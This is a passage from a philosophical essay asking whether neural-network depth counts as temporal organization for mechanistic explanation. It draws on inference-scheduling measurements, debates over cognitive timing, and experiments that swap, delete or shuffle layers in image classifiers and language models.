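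It is less clear whether megakernels cause such gains. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) rebuilt one existing megakernel as separate kernels and found that the separate version took 5.7 percent less time per decoding step. A second rebuilt system ran about as fast as the original. Both sides of this dispute are comparing schedules for the same computation.

Specialized chips widen the range. Taalas, a company that builds a model's weights into the chip, claims over 17,000 tokens per second for each user of Llama 3.1 8B, or roughly 60 microseconds per token. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras chips and 600 on Groq chips. Li and colleagues' H100 figure for Llama 3.1 8B, with four requests running together, is 6.1 milliseconds per token, about a hundred times the interval that Taalas claims. The ratio is rough because the conditions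 differ and the fastest figure is the manufacturer's own. Even if it is several times too high, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has no characteristic duration comparable to the opening time of a sodium channel.

### Layers spread over several chips

A large model may not fit on one chip. In *pipeline parallelism*, engineers assign each chip, or group of chips, a consecutive block of layers, and each block sends its activations to the next. Engineers call these blocks "stages", a third meaning of the word, after those used by interpretability researchers and mechanists. Most of the chips would be idle with only one piece of work in the pipeline, so systems split a long prompt into chunks and send them through one behind another. *RServe* (2025) explains that this works because each chunk depends only on the chunks before it. The result is the staggered timetable in the table above, where late layers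 process early text while early layers process later text.

*VPP* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the freedom in the dependency order more thoroughly. It divides the layers into four consecutive blocks. One group of chips holds the first and last blocks, and a second group holds the middle two, so each chunk travels from the first group to the second and back. While the second group runs the middle blocks on chunk k, the first group can run the last block on chunk k − 1 and the first block on chunk k + 1.

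These jobs fit together because later chunks have more earlier text to attend to and so take longer. If one block takes time t on chunk 0, it takes approximately (k + 1)t on chunk k. The first group's two jobs then take

$$kt + (k+2)t = 2(k+1)t,$$

which is also how long the second group needs for its two blocks. Neither group has to wait for the other, as long as the approximation holds.

Shi and colleagues then noticed that the two groups were sending each other data at the same time and stalling. They fixed this by swapping the order of the first group's two jobs, which was possible because the stall came "from operation ordering rather than an inherent data dependency". The swap exchanged late layers on earlier text with early layers on later text, the same kind of exchange as (2, 1) with (1, 3).

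The gaps can be long. With an ordinary pipeline on Huawei chips, DeepSeek-V3.1 took 307.9 seconds to process a prompt of 512,000 tokens. The chips computed for 252.6 seconds, sat idle for 38.6 and spent 16.7 on communication that they could not overlap with computing. Resizing the chunks to take similar times nearly halved the idle time, but the smaller chunks made computing less efficient, and the total rose to 322.2 seconds. Rearranging the blocks cut the idle share to 0.1 percent without resizing the chunks.

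Why smaller chunks should cost more is clear from *PipeAxes* (2026), which fits a formula to measurements of 42 pipeline configurations. The time a block of $L_s$ layers needs for $N$ tokens with $C$ tokens of context is

$$T_s = L_s\,\big(\beta_0 + (\alpha_0 + \gamma_0 C)N\big).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a fixed time per layer, mostly for loading weights, $\alpha_0$ is the MLP's time per token, and $\gamma_0 C$ is the time per token for attending to the context. Every chunk adds the fixed time again. For one large model, cutting the prompt into chunks of 128 tokens raised a block's total time from 173.9 to 1,202.6 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long for the same layers and text. A layer's running time therefore depends on how much text it processes at once and how much came before.

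### Other people's requests, and layers that run twice

Clock time also depends on who else is using the machine. Servers usually process requests from several users in one batch so that they can load the weights once for all of them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how one user's very long prompt can delay the others, who have to wait for its prefill to finish before they get their next token. The delay between two words of an answer then comes from a prompt that plays no part in computing that answer.

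Li and colleagues found a more abrupt case in an existing system that pads its batches to either 8 or 16 requests. When a ninth request joined a batch of eight, the system's use of the available memory bandwidth fell by about 44 percent. Each step therefore took well over 1.5 times as long for the original eight requests.

During training, a layer may run more than once on the same input. To adjust the weights, training software works backwards from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs activations from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many training runs keep only some and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Layer 3 can then run once before layer 20 and again after it. This breaks no dependency, because layer 3's result was available when layer 20 needed it. But one node of the forward graph now corresponds to two events,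 so layer 3's computation happened at two different times.

### What interventions on activations show

In the Dallas experiment, researchers suppressed the Texas features and the output changed. Experiments like this provide good evidence about the direction of dependence. Altering the activations at layer 10 during a forward pass may change those at layer 20, but altering layer 20 leaves layer 10 unchanged. In the two-layer network, altering the result of (1, 2) can change (2, 2) and (2, 3) but no other cells.

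The asymmetry holds within one forward pass. During text generation, a change at layer 20 may lead the software to select a different token, which then affects layer 10 at the next position. The dependency order allows this because layer 10 at the next position is a different cell from layer 10 at the position of the change.

Anyone can read the direction of dependence in a transformer from its code. An intervention adds evidence that a dependence the architecture permits makes a difference on a particular input. That evidence is useful because Lamport's relation covers only possible influence, and almost every cell can influence many others. An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Altering layer 20 may leave the output unchanged because later layers compensated, or because the altered activations didn't matter for that prompt. In either case, the dependence is still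 in the graph and may matter for another prompt.

Interventions of this kind cannot reveal durations. The experimenter sets some values and observes others, and all of these values are the same on every legal timetable, apart from rounding differences between implementations. If a forward pass that normally takes 600 microseconds stopped for an hour after layer 10, the altered activations, their effects at layer 20 and the final token would all be the same as without the pause. Lamport similarly notes that, without physical time, there is no way to tell a failed process from one that is pausing between events.

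Researchers need a clock to measure durations. Spector and colleagues used a dummy kernel that records the time, sleeps and records the time again, and they found that launching a kernel on an H100 takes between 1.3 and 2.1 microseconds. Li and colleagues read a timer on the chip during the decoding step. These measurements apply to a particular program on a particular machine, whereas an intervention result on the same model should carry over to a machine a hundred times faster. Philosophers can still dispute whether an order without durations is enough for temporal organization.

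## Arguments over whether depth counts as temporal organization

The case for counting depth as temporal organization comes down to a short argument:

1. The stages of a mechanism have a temporal order because each stage brings about the next.
2. Each layer of a neural network brings about part of what later layers work on.
3. The layers therefore have a temporal order, and depth supplies temporal organization.

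Premise 1 is what the new mechanists call productive continuity. In the sodium channel, for example, the pore opens before sodium enters because the opening lets the sodium in. The Dallas experiment supports premise 2 because suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features.

Critics can object that the argument leaves out rate and duration, which Machamer, Darden and Craver require along with order. They can also object that a layer may not "bring about" anything, because on one view a network is a mathematical function and functions don't do anything.

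### Rabiza's image classifier

Rabiza works the argument out for convolutional networks, which classify images. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds where the image resembles its pattern. An activation function (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero, and pooling merges neighbouring outputs into one. After several rounds of this, the last layers compute a score $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

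$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In Rabiza's mapping, the set-up conditions include initializing the network's parameters, and an image is "then introduced". Convolution, activation and pooling are the intermediate activities, and softmax marks the termination condition.

Rabiza rightly counts the weights as part of the set-up. They are in place before the network processes anything, like the structure of the channel protein at rest. Unlike the protein, which changes shape as the channel opens, the weights stay the same during processing. The word "initializing" can be confusing here, because in machine learning it usually means giving a network random weights before training, and a network that is about to classify an image needs its trained weights. Training is a separate process that produces those weights. This is consistent with the mapping, since set-up conditions can result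 from earlier processes.

The image is wrongly left out of the classifier's set-up. Machamer and colleagues include the spreading depolarization in the sodium channel's set-up, although it is what sets off everything else. They want the set-up to show what will happen next, and no one can tell that from a classifier's weights without an image.

Softmax is also misplaced, because it is an activity and a termination condition is a state. The end state is the list of probabilities, though whether that list is the right endpoint depends on the phenomenon. Softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so the scores it receives are enough to explain why the network labelled a picture "cat", but we need the softmax to explain why the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9. Machamer and colleagues could accept either endpoint, since one reason for privileging an endpoint is that researchers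 set out to understand it.

With these repairs the mapping works, and it gives a network a beginning, a middle and an end. It contains no rates or durations.

### Stages and levels

Rabiza then says that the mechanisms in these networks "form multilevel hierarchies". His example is convolution, which the network applies repeatedly to help classify the image. A single convolution is indeed part of the whole network's activity. But he has just described how "higher layers" capture more complex shapes, and a reader could easily, but wrongly, infer that later layers are at a higher level of the mechanism.

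The layers of a neural network are not levels in the sense that mechanists use. Machamer and colleagues treat levels as wholes and their parts. The activation of the sodium channel, for example, is a component of depolarization, which is a component of the signalling between neurons. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, add that each component is in turn a mechanism, whose own parts explain what it can do. Layer 1 is not a component of layer 5. Both are components of the network, and a filter is a component of its layer.

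One of Rabiza's case studies contains both relations. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. Detectors for simple oriented patterns feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The families are parts of the circuit, but they also follow one another as stages. To test their account, the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to match it. The resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones, which is good evidence that the researchers had found stages that can produce curve detection.

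Eye detectors supply input to face detectors but are not parts of them. People probably mistake them for parts because the eyes in the pictures are parts of faces.

This affects the argument about time because a part does not come before the whole it belongs to. For example, the voltage gate rotates while the neuron depolarizes. If layer 1 were a part of layer 5, it would be active during layer 5's activity, and depth would not be a temporal order. Anyone who argues that depth is temporal therefore has to treat the layers as stages.

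### The argument from time

The objection about rate and duration has a precedent in cognitive science. Tim van Gelder defends the *dynamical hypothesis*, which holds that people and other cognitive agents are dynamical systems and that scientists can understand them that way. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to a rule, often a differential equation. In the rival symbolic theory, thinking is a series of discrete steps that transform symbols according to rules.

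In 1995 van Gelder and Robert Port argued that symbolic models are incomplete because "cognitive processes always unfold in real time" and the models omit real time. Differential equations include time from the start. If the argument works against symbolic models, it should also work against a description of a network that lists its layers but gives no durations.

Weiskopf, in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, finds two claims in van Gelder and Port's premise. The first is that time is continuous and a cognitive system has a state at every point in time. The second, which their argument needs, is that the system is in a *different* cognitive state at practically every instant. Weiskopf agrees that time is continuous but objects that the second claim does not follow. In a fraction of a second, neurotransmitters diffuse a little further and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, but even if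 every mental state is a physical state, not every physical change has to be a mental change. The same objection applies to networks, because a chip's voltages pass through countless intermediate values while it computes layer 4, and none of them is an extra layer.

The other claim is that the timing of events always matters to how the system works. Weiskopf mostly accepts this, since a listener who takes too long to parse one sentence will miss the next. But he denies that a theory of cognition must include everything that matters to the organism. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation, reads and writes symbols on a tape in discrete steps, and it makes no sense to ask how long it spent in its 209th state. In Weiskopf's words, "Turing Machine time is just order". The same is true of layers, except that a Turing machine's steps form a single sequence, whereas a transformer's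 dependencies leave many computations unordered relative to one another.

Weiskopf takes the underlying view from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. If neurons and silicon can carry out the same mental process, they may take different amounts of time to do it, so Pylyshyn attributes the duration to whatever physically realizes the process. He would do so even if every possible realizer took equally long to divide 256 by 16. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, but the argument about networks does not depend on it. The physical systems that run networks plainly differ in speed, and reported times per token for Llama 3.1 8B vary by a factor of about a hundred.

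### Adding the durations afterwards

A symbolic theorist who wants to predict durations can *supplement* a model with assumptions about how long its basic operations take. For layers that run one after another, the simplest supplement is

$$T = \tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_L,$$

where $\tau_l$ is the time that a given machine needs for layer $l$, including any waiting. The formula in *PipeAxes*, which predicts a block's running time from measurements, is a more realistic supplement of this kind.

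Dynamicists object that such times are free parameters, which a modeller can set to whatever fits the data. Weiskopf answers that this is true of most parameters in complex models. A value fitted to one task can also turn out wrong for another task that uses the same operation, and facts about neurons might eventually fix it independently. He adds that Decision Field Theory, a favourite example of the dynamicists, has the same problem. The theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, models how people choose between options. Its earlier versions proceed in discrete steps and cannot predict how long a decision takes. To predict decision times in seconds, Busemeyer and Townsend add a parameter $h$, the time it takes to consider one pair of possible consequences, and set it by fitting the data.

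I think this is a good reply to the charge that supplements are arbitrary, and it is even better for networks, because engineers can measure $\tau_l$. But it helps the defender of depth less than it seems to, because moving the network to another machine may change every $\tau_l$ while the order and the output stay the same. The durations come from the machine, and depth only determines how many of them to add up.

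Clock time can also limit how deep a network may be, even though depth does not determine clock time. Allen Newell's *real-time constraint* uses the time people need for a simple behaviour and the time neurons need for elementary processing to limit how many operations can occur in sequence. If an operation takes 10 milliseconds and the behaviour takes half a second, at most 50 operations can follow one another. Similarly, an engineer who has to deliver a token every 10 milliseconds can use at most 50 successive layers if each takes 0.2 milliseconds.

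Psychologists also use durations as evidence about order. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, were shown a test number and had to say whether it was on the list. They took equally long whether or not it was. If they had stopped at the first match, they would have been faster on average when there was one, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before answering. Pylyshyn thinks response times are properly used this way, to help decide between algorithms, but that a cognitive model need not predict them. Interpretability researchers rarely need an inference like Sternberg's, because they can read the order of the layers from the code.

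### Why the reply is awkward for mechanists

Weiskopf thinks the dispute is about what psychology should explain. Dynamicists want detailed, moment-by-moment predictions of what an individual will do. He worries that laws tailored this closely to one individual would be "little better than mathematical biography", and he prefers generalizations that hold across many individuals and, if possible, across different kinds of hardware. An explanation of "Austin" that included the time an H100 spends storing activations would be biography in this sense, because it would cover only one program on one chip.

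But a mechanist can't simply adopt this defence. It requires a level of explanation that is independent of the machinery, and Boone and Piccinini reject that independence for cognition. They think explanations at different levels have to fit together into one account of parts and wholes. If a mechanist defends depth by calling time a matter of implementation, the explanation looks more like the kind mechanists set out to replace.

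The mechanist does better to specify the phenomenon. On the demanding reading of the requirement, timing has to make a difference to the phenomenon. It does for the action potential but not for the completion "Austin", since a slower chip would produce the same word. Rabiza mentions cases where hardware does affect performance, such as image recognition on inadequate hardware in a self-driving car. If the phenomenon is that the car recognizes a pedestrian in time to stop, then the explanation has to include the chip and the speed of the layers as well as the network's depth.

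The objection therefore shows that depth does not supply everything Machamer and colleagues list. But an order without durations can still explain which word a model outputs, and adding the durations would not improve that explanation.

### Does composing functions produce anything?

One objection is that calling layers "stages" confuses nested brackets with a series of events. We can write a three-layer network as $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, a mathematical function that pairs inputs with outputs. On this view, the value of the expression does not come into existence step by step, just as 4 squared is 16 whether or not anyone calculates it.

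The objection has some support from both sides. Machamer and colleagues call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe mechanisms only by their inputs, outputs and changes of state, because mechanisms do things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as mathematical objects, "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". But they also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be *ontic*, which they define as consisting of real, physical entities. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the explanations are about networks running on machines.

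A deep linear network makes the problem concrete. Each of its layers multiplies its input by a matrix and does nothing else:

$$y = W_3 W_2 W_1 x$$

Take, for example,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 2), the first layer gives (3, 2), the second gives (3, 5) and the third gives (5, 3). But we can also multiply the matrices together in advance:

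$$W = W_3 W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This single matrix turns (1, 2) into (5, 3) without the intermediate states (3, 2) and (3, 5), and it matches the three-layer network on every other input. We could also give the same function a hundred layers by inserting 97 layers that multiply by one into the three-layer network. So the function does not determine how many layers there are or whether there are any intermediate states.

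A nonlinear step between the matrices keeps most real networks from collapsing this way. With ReLU, for example, two layers can compute the absolute value of a number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. No single matrix can do this, because a matrix that turns $x$ into $y$ must turn $-x$ into $-y$, while $x$ and $-x$ have the same absolute value.

That doesn't fully answer the objection. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so in principle a table listing the right output for every prompt up to some length could replace it. With 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly ten tokens, the table would need about $10^{47}$ rows. Nobody could build it, but it would give the same outputs as the network and have no layers. The linear case differs only in that the replacement is small enough to write down.

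Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. The matrix $W$ meets this standard for the three-layer network but fails their stricter, layer-by-layer one because it does not predict the states after layers 1 and 2.

The two networks compute the same function, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we change the first layer's result from (3, 2) to (3, 0) before the second layer uses it, the output changes from (5, 3) to (3, 3). The one-matrix network has no intermediate result to change.

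So the objection is right that stages don't follow from the function. Depth is a property of a way of computing the function, and anyone who defends depth as temporal organization has to show that the network is actually computed that way. Reading the code might not settle this, because software that prepares the linear network for a chip could multiply the three matrices together first, so that a network written with three layers runs as one.

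### What a running machine adds

When a network runs on a chip, differences in voltage represent digits, and circuits produce changes in those voltages. Machamer and colleagues hold that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism only when physical events of this kind carry it out.

The sodium channel's voltage gate and pore lining are different pieces of protein, whereas the layers of a deep network can share hardware. Rabiza points out that most deep networks have no physical node for each artificial neuron, and that machines simulate them with matrix operations. On a GPU, the same processors may compute layer 3 and later layer 20, using different weights from memory. I don't think this disqualifies the layers as stages, because one tool can perform successive steps in making something. But it does mean that a layer's activity is carried out by a set of stored weights together with whichever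 processors are using them.

Rabiza, following Piccinini, describes such systems as *medium-independent*. A computing mechanism manipulates vehicles, such as strings of digits, according to rules that depend only on differences between portions of those vehicles. The medium can be voltages, gears or magnets, as long as it has enough distinguishable states and the parts follow the rules. Boone and Piccinini still insist that a concrete mechanism has to perform the computation, whatever the medium.

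Rabiza also quotes a bolder passage in which Piccinini extends the idea to Turing machines that nobody has built. Piccinini treats the tape and the processing device as components with functions and an organization, since the device moves along the tape one square at a time. Rabiza says a mathematically defined machine relates to a physical one as a geometric triangle relates to a triangular object. I think this comparison weakens his argument, because a mathematically defined network has an order of dependence but no durations, just as a geometric triangle has angles but no weight. The network also doesn't produce anything, unless "produce" means only that later values depend on earlier ones.

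### Sketches, schemata and the question asked

Mechanists have another way to accommodate descriptions that leave out the hardware. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that a functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities, is a mechanism sketch. It omits some of the structure and becomes a complete mechanistic explanation once that structure is filled in. If this applies to networks, an account in terms of layers is an unfinished mechanistic explanation, and its missing durations are details to fill in later.

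Rabiza calls functional accounts of deep networks sketches for this reason, and says they omit some structural details intentionally. Boone and Piccinini call a description a *schema* if it omits details deliberately, and a *sketch* if it omits details that nobody knows yet. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential started as a sketch and became a schema once scientists learned the missing details but left them out to keep the model general.

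Accounts of language models are often both schemas and sketches. The Dallas graph is a schema in leaving out the workings of the chip, which engineers know and interpretability researchers can ignore. It is a sketch in taking the attention patterns as given without explaining them. The missing durations are among the details of the chip. They would also differ from machine to machine, so the layered description is a complete account of an order that many timed processes share, rather than an unfinished account of one such process.

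Critics such as Weiskopf and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro deny that an explanation is incomplete just because it leaves out structure. Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver, but only for explanations of a single event that are not *contrastive*. "Why did Socrates die rather than live?" is contrastive, and the poison is almost all we need to mention to answer it. A non-contrastive explanation of his death has to include everything that could have made a difference to it. Rumana concedes that structure can be left out without loss from contrastive explanations and from general explanations of a type of behaviour.

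This concession covers most of what interpretability researchers ask. Some of their questions are contrastive, such as "Why did the model output 'Austin' rather than 'Sacramento'?", which the Texas features answer. Others are general, such as "Why do language models merge the pieces of a word in their early layers?" Omitting durations does not make the answer to either question incomplete. But if these explanations are not sketches, Piccinini and Craver's argument no longer shows that they are mechanistic, so the defender of depth would need another reason to call them that. Rumana thinks the wider dispute depends on whether we can define a task independently of the mechanism that performs it, which remains open.

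### Explaining the model and explaining the run

According to the replies so far, physical production happens when a particular program runs on a particular machine, but interpretability researchers usually explain the model. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* clarifies this difference by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code realizes that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, including its hardware and input data. Creel argues that we can have any of these without the others.

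In one of Creel's examples of a problem at the level of the run, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, which can corrupt the data. Nobody could find this error by studying the algorithm or the code, because both are correct.

A cosmic ray could also flip a bit in one of a network's stored activations, and the effect would depend on when it struck. The output may change if layer 4 has yet to read the activation, but it will not if every computation that needs the activation has already finished. In a normal run the output does not depend on clock time, but explaining this failure would require a record of when the strike and the computations happened on that machine.

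Rabiza concedes that mechanistic explanations of networks typically do not give run transparency, because they are about abstract, mathematically specified models. He needs the physical system to answer the objection that functions don't produce anything, but the explanations he defends leave most of it out. He can still say that the abstract account describes an order that every correct run respects, but not that it describes how a run produces its result from one moment to the next.

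Creel also disagrees with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who suggested that some computations are opaque partly because they are too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that even simple computer calculations are too fast to follow, but we can understand them afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a complex program would not make it intelligible. Someone could trace an image through every layer of a network and predict its classification without learning why the network classifies images successfully. To understand that, we need to know what each step contributes as well as the speed and order of the layers.

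### The conditions depth meets

Whether depth meets the conditions for temporal organization depends on what we mean by "the network". The term could refer to the function alone, to a layered computation described without any machine, or to a run on a particular machine that computes each layer.

| Condition | Function alone | Layered computation | Run on a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No, since one layer or many can compute it | Yes, the dependency order | Yes, the dependency order plus whatever the timetable adds |
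| Rate and duration | No | No | Yes, but the machine, the software and the workload help to set them |
| Productive continuity | No | Yes if counterfactual dependence is enough, no if it takes physical activities | Yes on either view |
| Privileged start | No, only an input value | Yes, the weights and the input | Yes, the same, held in memory |
| Privileged end | No, only an output value | Yes, the state that answers the question asked | Yes, the same, reached at a particular time |

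By a network's depth, people usually mean the layered computation. It meets the condition of order, and it has a start and an end once someone has chosen a phenomenon. It has productive continuity on Craver's counterfactual view but not on Machamer's. The run meets every condition if activities only need to have *some* rate and duration. If their timing also has to make a difference to the phenomenon, the run does not meet them all when the phenomenon is the completion "Austin", but it does when a car has to recognize a pedestrian before it hits them.

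## How much trained networks depend on the order of their layers

An architecture fixes the order of a network's layers, but the trained network may not depend on that order. For example, layer 20 receives whatever layer 3 added to the residual stream but may not use it. Researchers can test this by swapping two layers of a trained network, leaving one out, or running several in parallel.

Swapping layers is an interchange test of the kind Craver describes. It differs from running the same computations on another timetable, which leaves every result unchanged. If a machine runs layer 11 before layer 10, both layers get inputs they would not normally get, and the network computes a different function. The experiments measure how much that function differs from the original.

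### When two blocks commute

Suppose one residual block adds f(x) = 0.1x to a number x, and another adds g(x) = 0.1. Starting from x = 1, running f first gives 1.1 and then 1.20. Running g first also gives 1.1, but f then adds a tenth of 1.1, so the result is 1.21. With the larger updates f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2, the result is 5 if f runs first and 9 if g runs first.

| What runs, starting from 1 | Small updates | Large updates |
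|---|---|---|
| f, then g | 1.20 | 5 |
| g, then f | 1.21 | 9 |
| f and g side by side, both working on the original 1 | 1.20 | 5 |
| Only one of them | 1.10 | 3 |

For any two blocks, the result with g first minus the result with f first is

$$\big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big] - \big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big].$$

Each bracket is the amount by which one block's update changes when the other block runs first. Here g adds the same amount whatever it receives, so its bracket is zero. The bracket for f is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with the small updates and 2 × 2 = 4 with the large ones. Making both updates 20 times larger therefore makes the difference between the results of the two orders 400 times larger. Small updates nearly *commute*, meaning their order hardly affects the result. Large updates also commute if neither block uses what the other adds. Small updates also resemble short steps along a continuous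 flow.

Two residual blocks can give the same result in either order and still depend on each other. Suppose one block adds 2x to its input x, and the other adds 3x. Starting from 1, both orders give 12, but running the blocks side by side gives only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because neither block receives the other's output. So a harmless swap doesn't show that two layers are independent. Researchers have to run the layers side by side, or remove one and check whether the other still adds the same thing.

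### Paths through a residual network

Some of the best-known early experiments used image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, start from the fact that a signal can either go through a residual block or take the connection that skips it. A network with n blocks therefore has 2^n paths from input to output. If three blocks simply multiplied their inputs by a, b and c, the network would compute

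$$(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)\,x = x + (a+b+c)\,x + (ab+ac+bc)\,x + abc\,x.$$

One of the eight terms skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. In general, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also points out, the number of paths through exactly k of n blocks is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

Most paths are of medium length. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of them go through 19 to 35 blocks.

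Real blocks are nonlinear, so the output no longer splits into one term per path. The third block receives a sum, and processing a sum is not the same as processing its parts separately and adding the results. For example, a block that squares its input turns 1 + 2 into 9, but squaring 1 and 2 separately and adding the squares gives 5. The diagram still contains the paths, but in general we can't determine how much each one contributed to the output.

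Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Only deleting blocks that reduce the image's resolution made a noticeable difference. They did the same to a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, and deleting any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting more blocks from the residual network raised its error gradually, to around 0.2 after ten deletions. When they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, the error also rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

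They explain this by comparing the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Deleting one block removes half the paths, and deleting ten leaves about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, which looks like a slip), but a large ensemble can lose most of its members and still predict well. The comparison has a weakness. The paths share the same 54 blocks, so they aren't separate networks, and their number is a poor guide to the network's redundancy. If each block makes only a small change, the arithmetic of small updates predicts much the same results without treating the paths as an ensemble.

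Veit and colleagues also measured which paths carry the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. Nearly all of it came from paths between 10 and 34 layers deep. This finding concerns how the network learns and doesn't show that the trained network computes its answers in only 10 to 34 steps.

### Swapping and deleting layers in language models

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) tried all 66 ways of swapping two layers in BERT-base, an early 12-layer language model from Google, and measured its accuracy at judging how one sentence bears on another, with three possible answers. Swaps between distant layers generally did more damage than swaps between neighbours, but accuracy was still 62 percent after swapping layers 1 and 11, and 70 percent after swapping layers 1 and 12. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated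 the deletion experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial.

Lad and colleagues based their four stages of inference partly on experiments like these. They took four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 to 32 layers), swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and separately deleted layers one at a time. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original accuracy. The exceptions were at the ends:

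- Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The models did not get stuck on one token but became extremely uncertain about all of them. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.
- Swapping the last two layers was just as bad for Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which may have made it more redundant, and its layers have fewer parameters each. The experiments could not settle which difference mattered.

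In the middle of the networks, a swap did less harm than a deletion, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some operations commute. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swap can do less harm than a deletion even when the order matters a great deal. Suppose a network's trained order is g then f, with the large updates from the table. Swapping them changes the output from 9 to 5, and deleting either one changes it from 9 to 3. The swaps also did little harm in absolute terms, which better supports the conclusion that some operations commute.

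Swapping neighbouring layers is also about the smallest possible change of order, since it reverses only one of the 276 pairs of layers in a 24-layer model. If the Texas features in the Dallas example arose in layer 3 and the Austin features in layer 20, no such swap would put the Austin features before the Texas features.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes two tests that people often conflate. *Interchange* swaps two layers' weights, so each layer runs at the other's depth. *Replacement* copies one layer over another, so the first runs twice and the second doesn't run. Both tests compare the altered model's predictions with the original's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

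In Llama 3.1 8B, interchange disturbed the predictions less than replacement did for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. Interchanging layers 25 and 26 produced a divergence of only 0.001. In Qwen3-8B, every replacement between neighbours produced a divergence of at least 0.10, so layers in that model are poor substitutes for each other, even when interchanging them has little effect. Garcia used each test to choose three of Qwen's 36 layers for removal. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 10 percent when the layers were chosen by interchange and by 48 percent when they were chosen by replacement. In Llama, it rose by roughly 40 percent with either test. In two Pythia models, the gap between the tests grew over the course of training.

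Garcia infers that if two layers can be swapped, each works almost independently of what the other adds. That doesn't necessarily follow. The functions f(x) = 2x and h(x) = 3x commute, yet applying f first doubles the update h makes, and applying h first triples the update f makes.

### Shuffling, repeating and parallelizing

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed the order much more severely. Working mainly with the 32-layer Llama2-7B, they left some layers at each end in place and altered all the layers between them, again without retraining. They tested the results on five benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. Every variant got worse as they altered more layers. From most to least harmful, the variants were:

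- replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one, which soon brought the model down to guessing
- skipping the middle layers
- running them side by side and averaging their outputs
- running them in reverse order
- running them in a random order (averaged over ten shuffles), or running them side by side and feeding the average back in several times

The middle layers evidently do different things, because copies of one layer can't replace them all. They still contribute something useful in the wrong order, since the network performs better with them shuffled or reversed than without them. A random order probably works better than a reversed one because it keeps about half the pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal keeps none.

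Running layers side by side does more harm than reversing them, which is odd because each layer run side by side at least gets an input that some layer produced in the normal order. Averaging the outputs may explain this. If each layer's output includes the stream it received, as it usually does in a transformer, averaging M outputs keeps the stream at full strength but divides the layers' combined update by M. Feeding the result back in several times would then restore the lost strength, and the number of repetitions needed should grow with M. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers. They suggest instead that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, as someone might paint wheels only after seeing the body of a car. Both effects may be present, and the experiment does not separate them.

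Performance fell much more on some tasks than on others. Under most variants, it declined fastest on mathematical word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and science exam questions, and less on tests of common sense. When the layers ran side by side, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the word problems. In one word problem, about the cost of three sets of clothes, the altered model set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. The intact model got both right. One example can't show that arithmetic errors explain the decline in general, but it suggests that the altered model can still choose the right operations when it can no longer carry them out.

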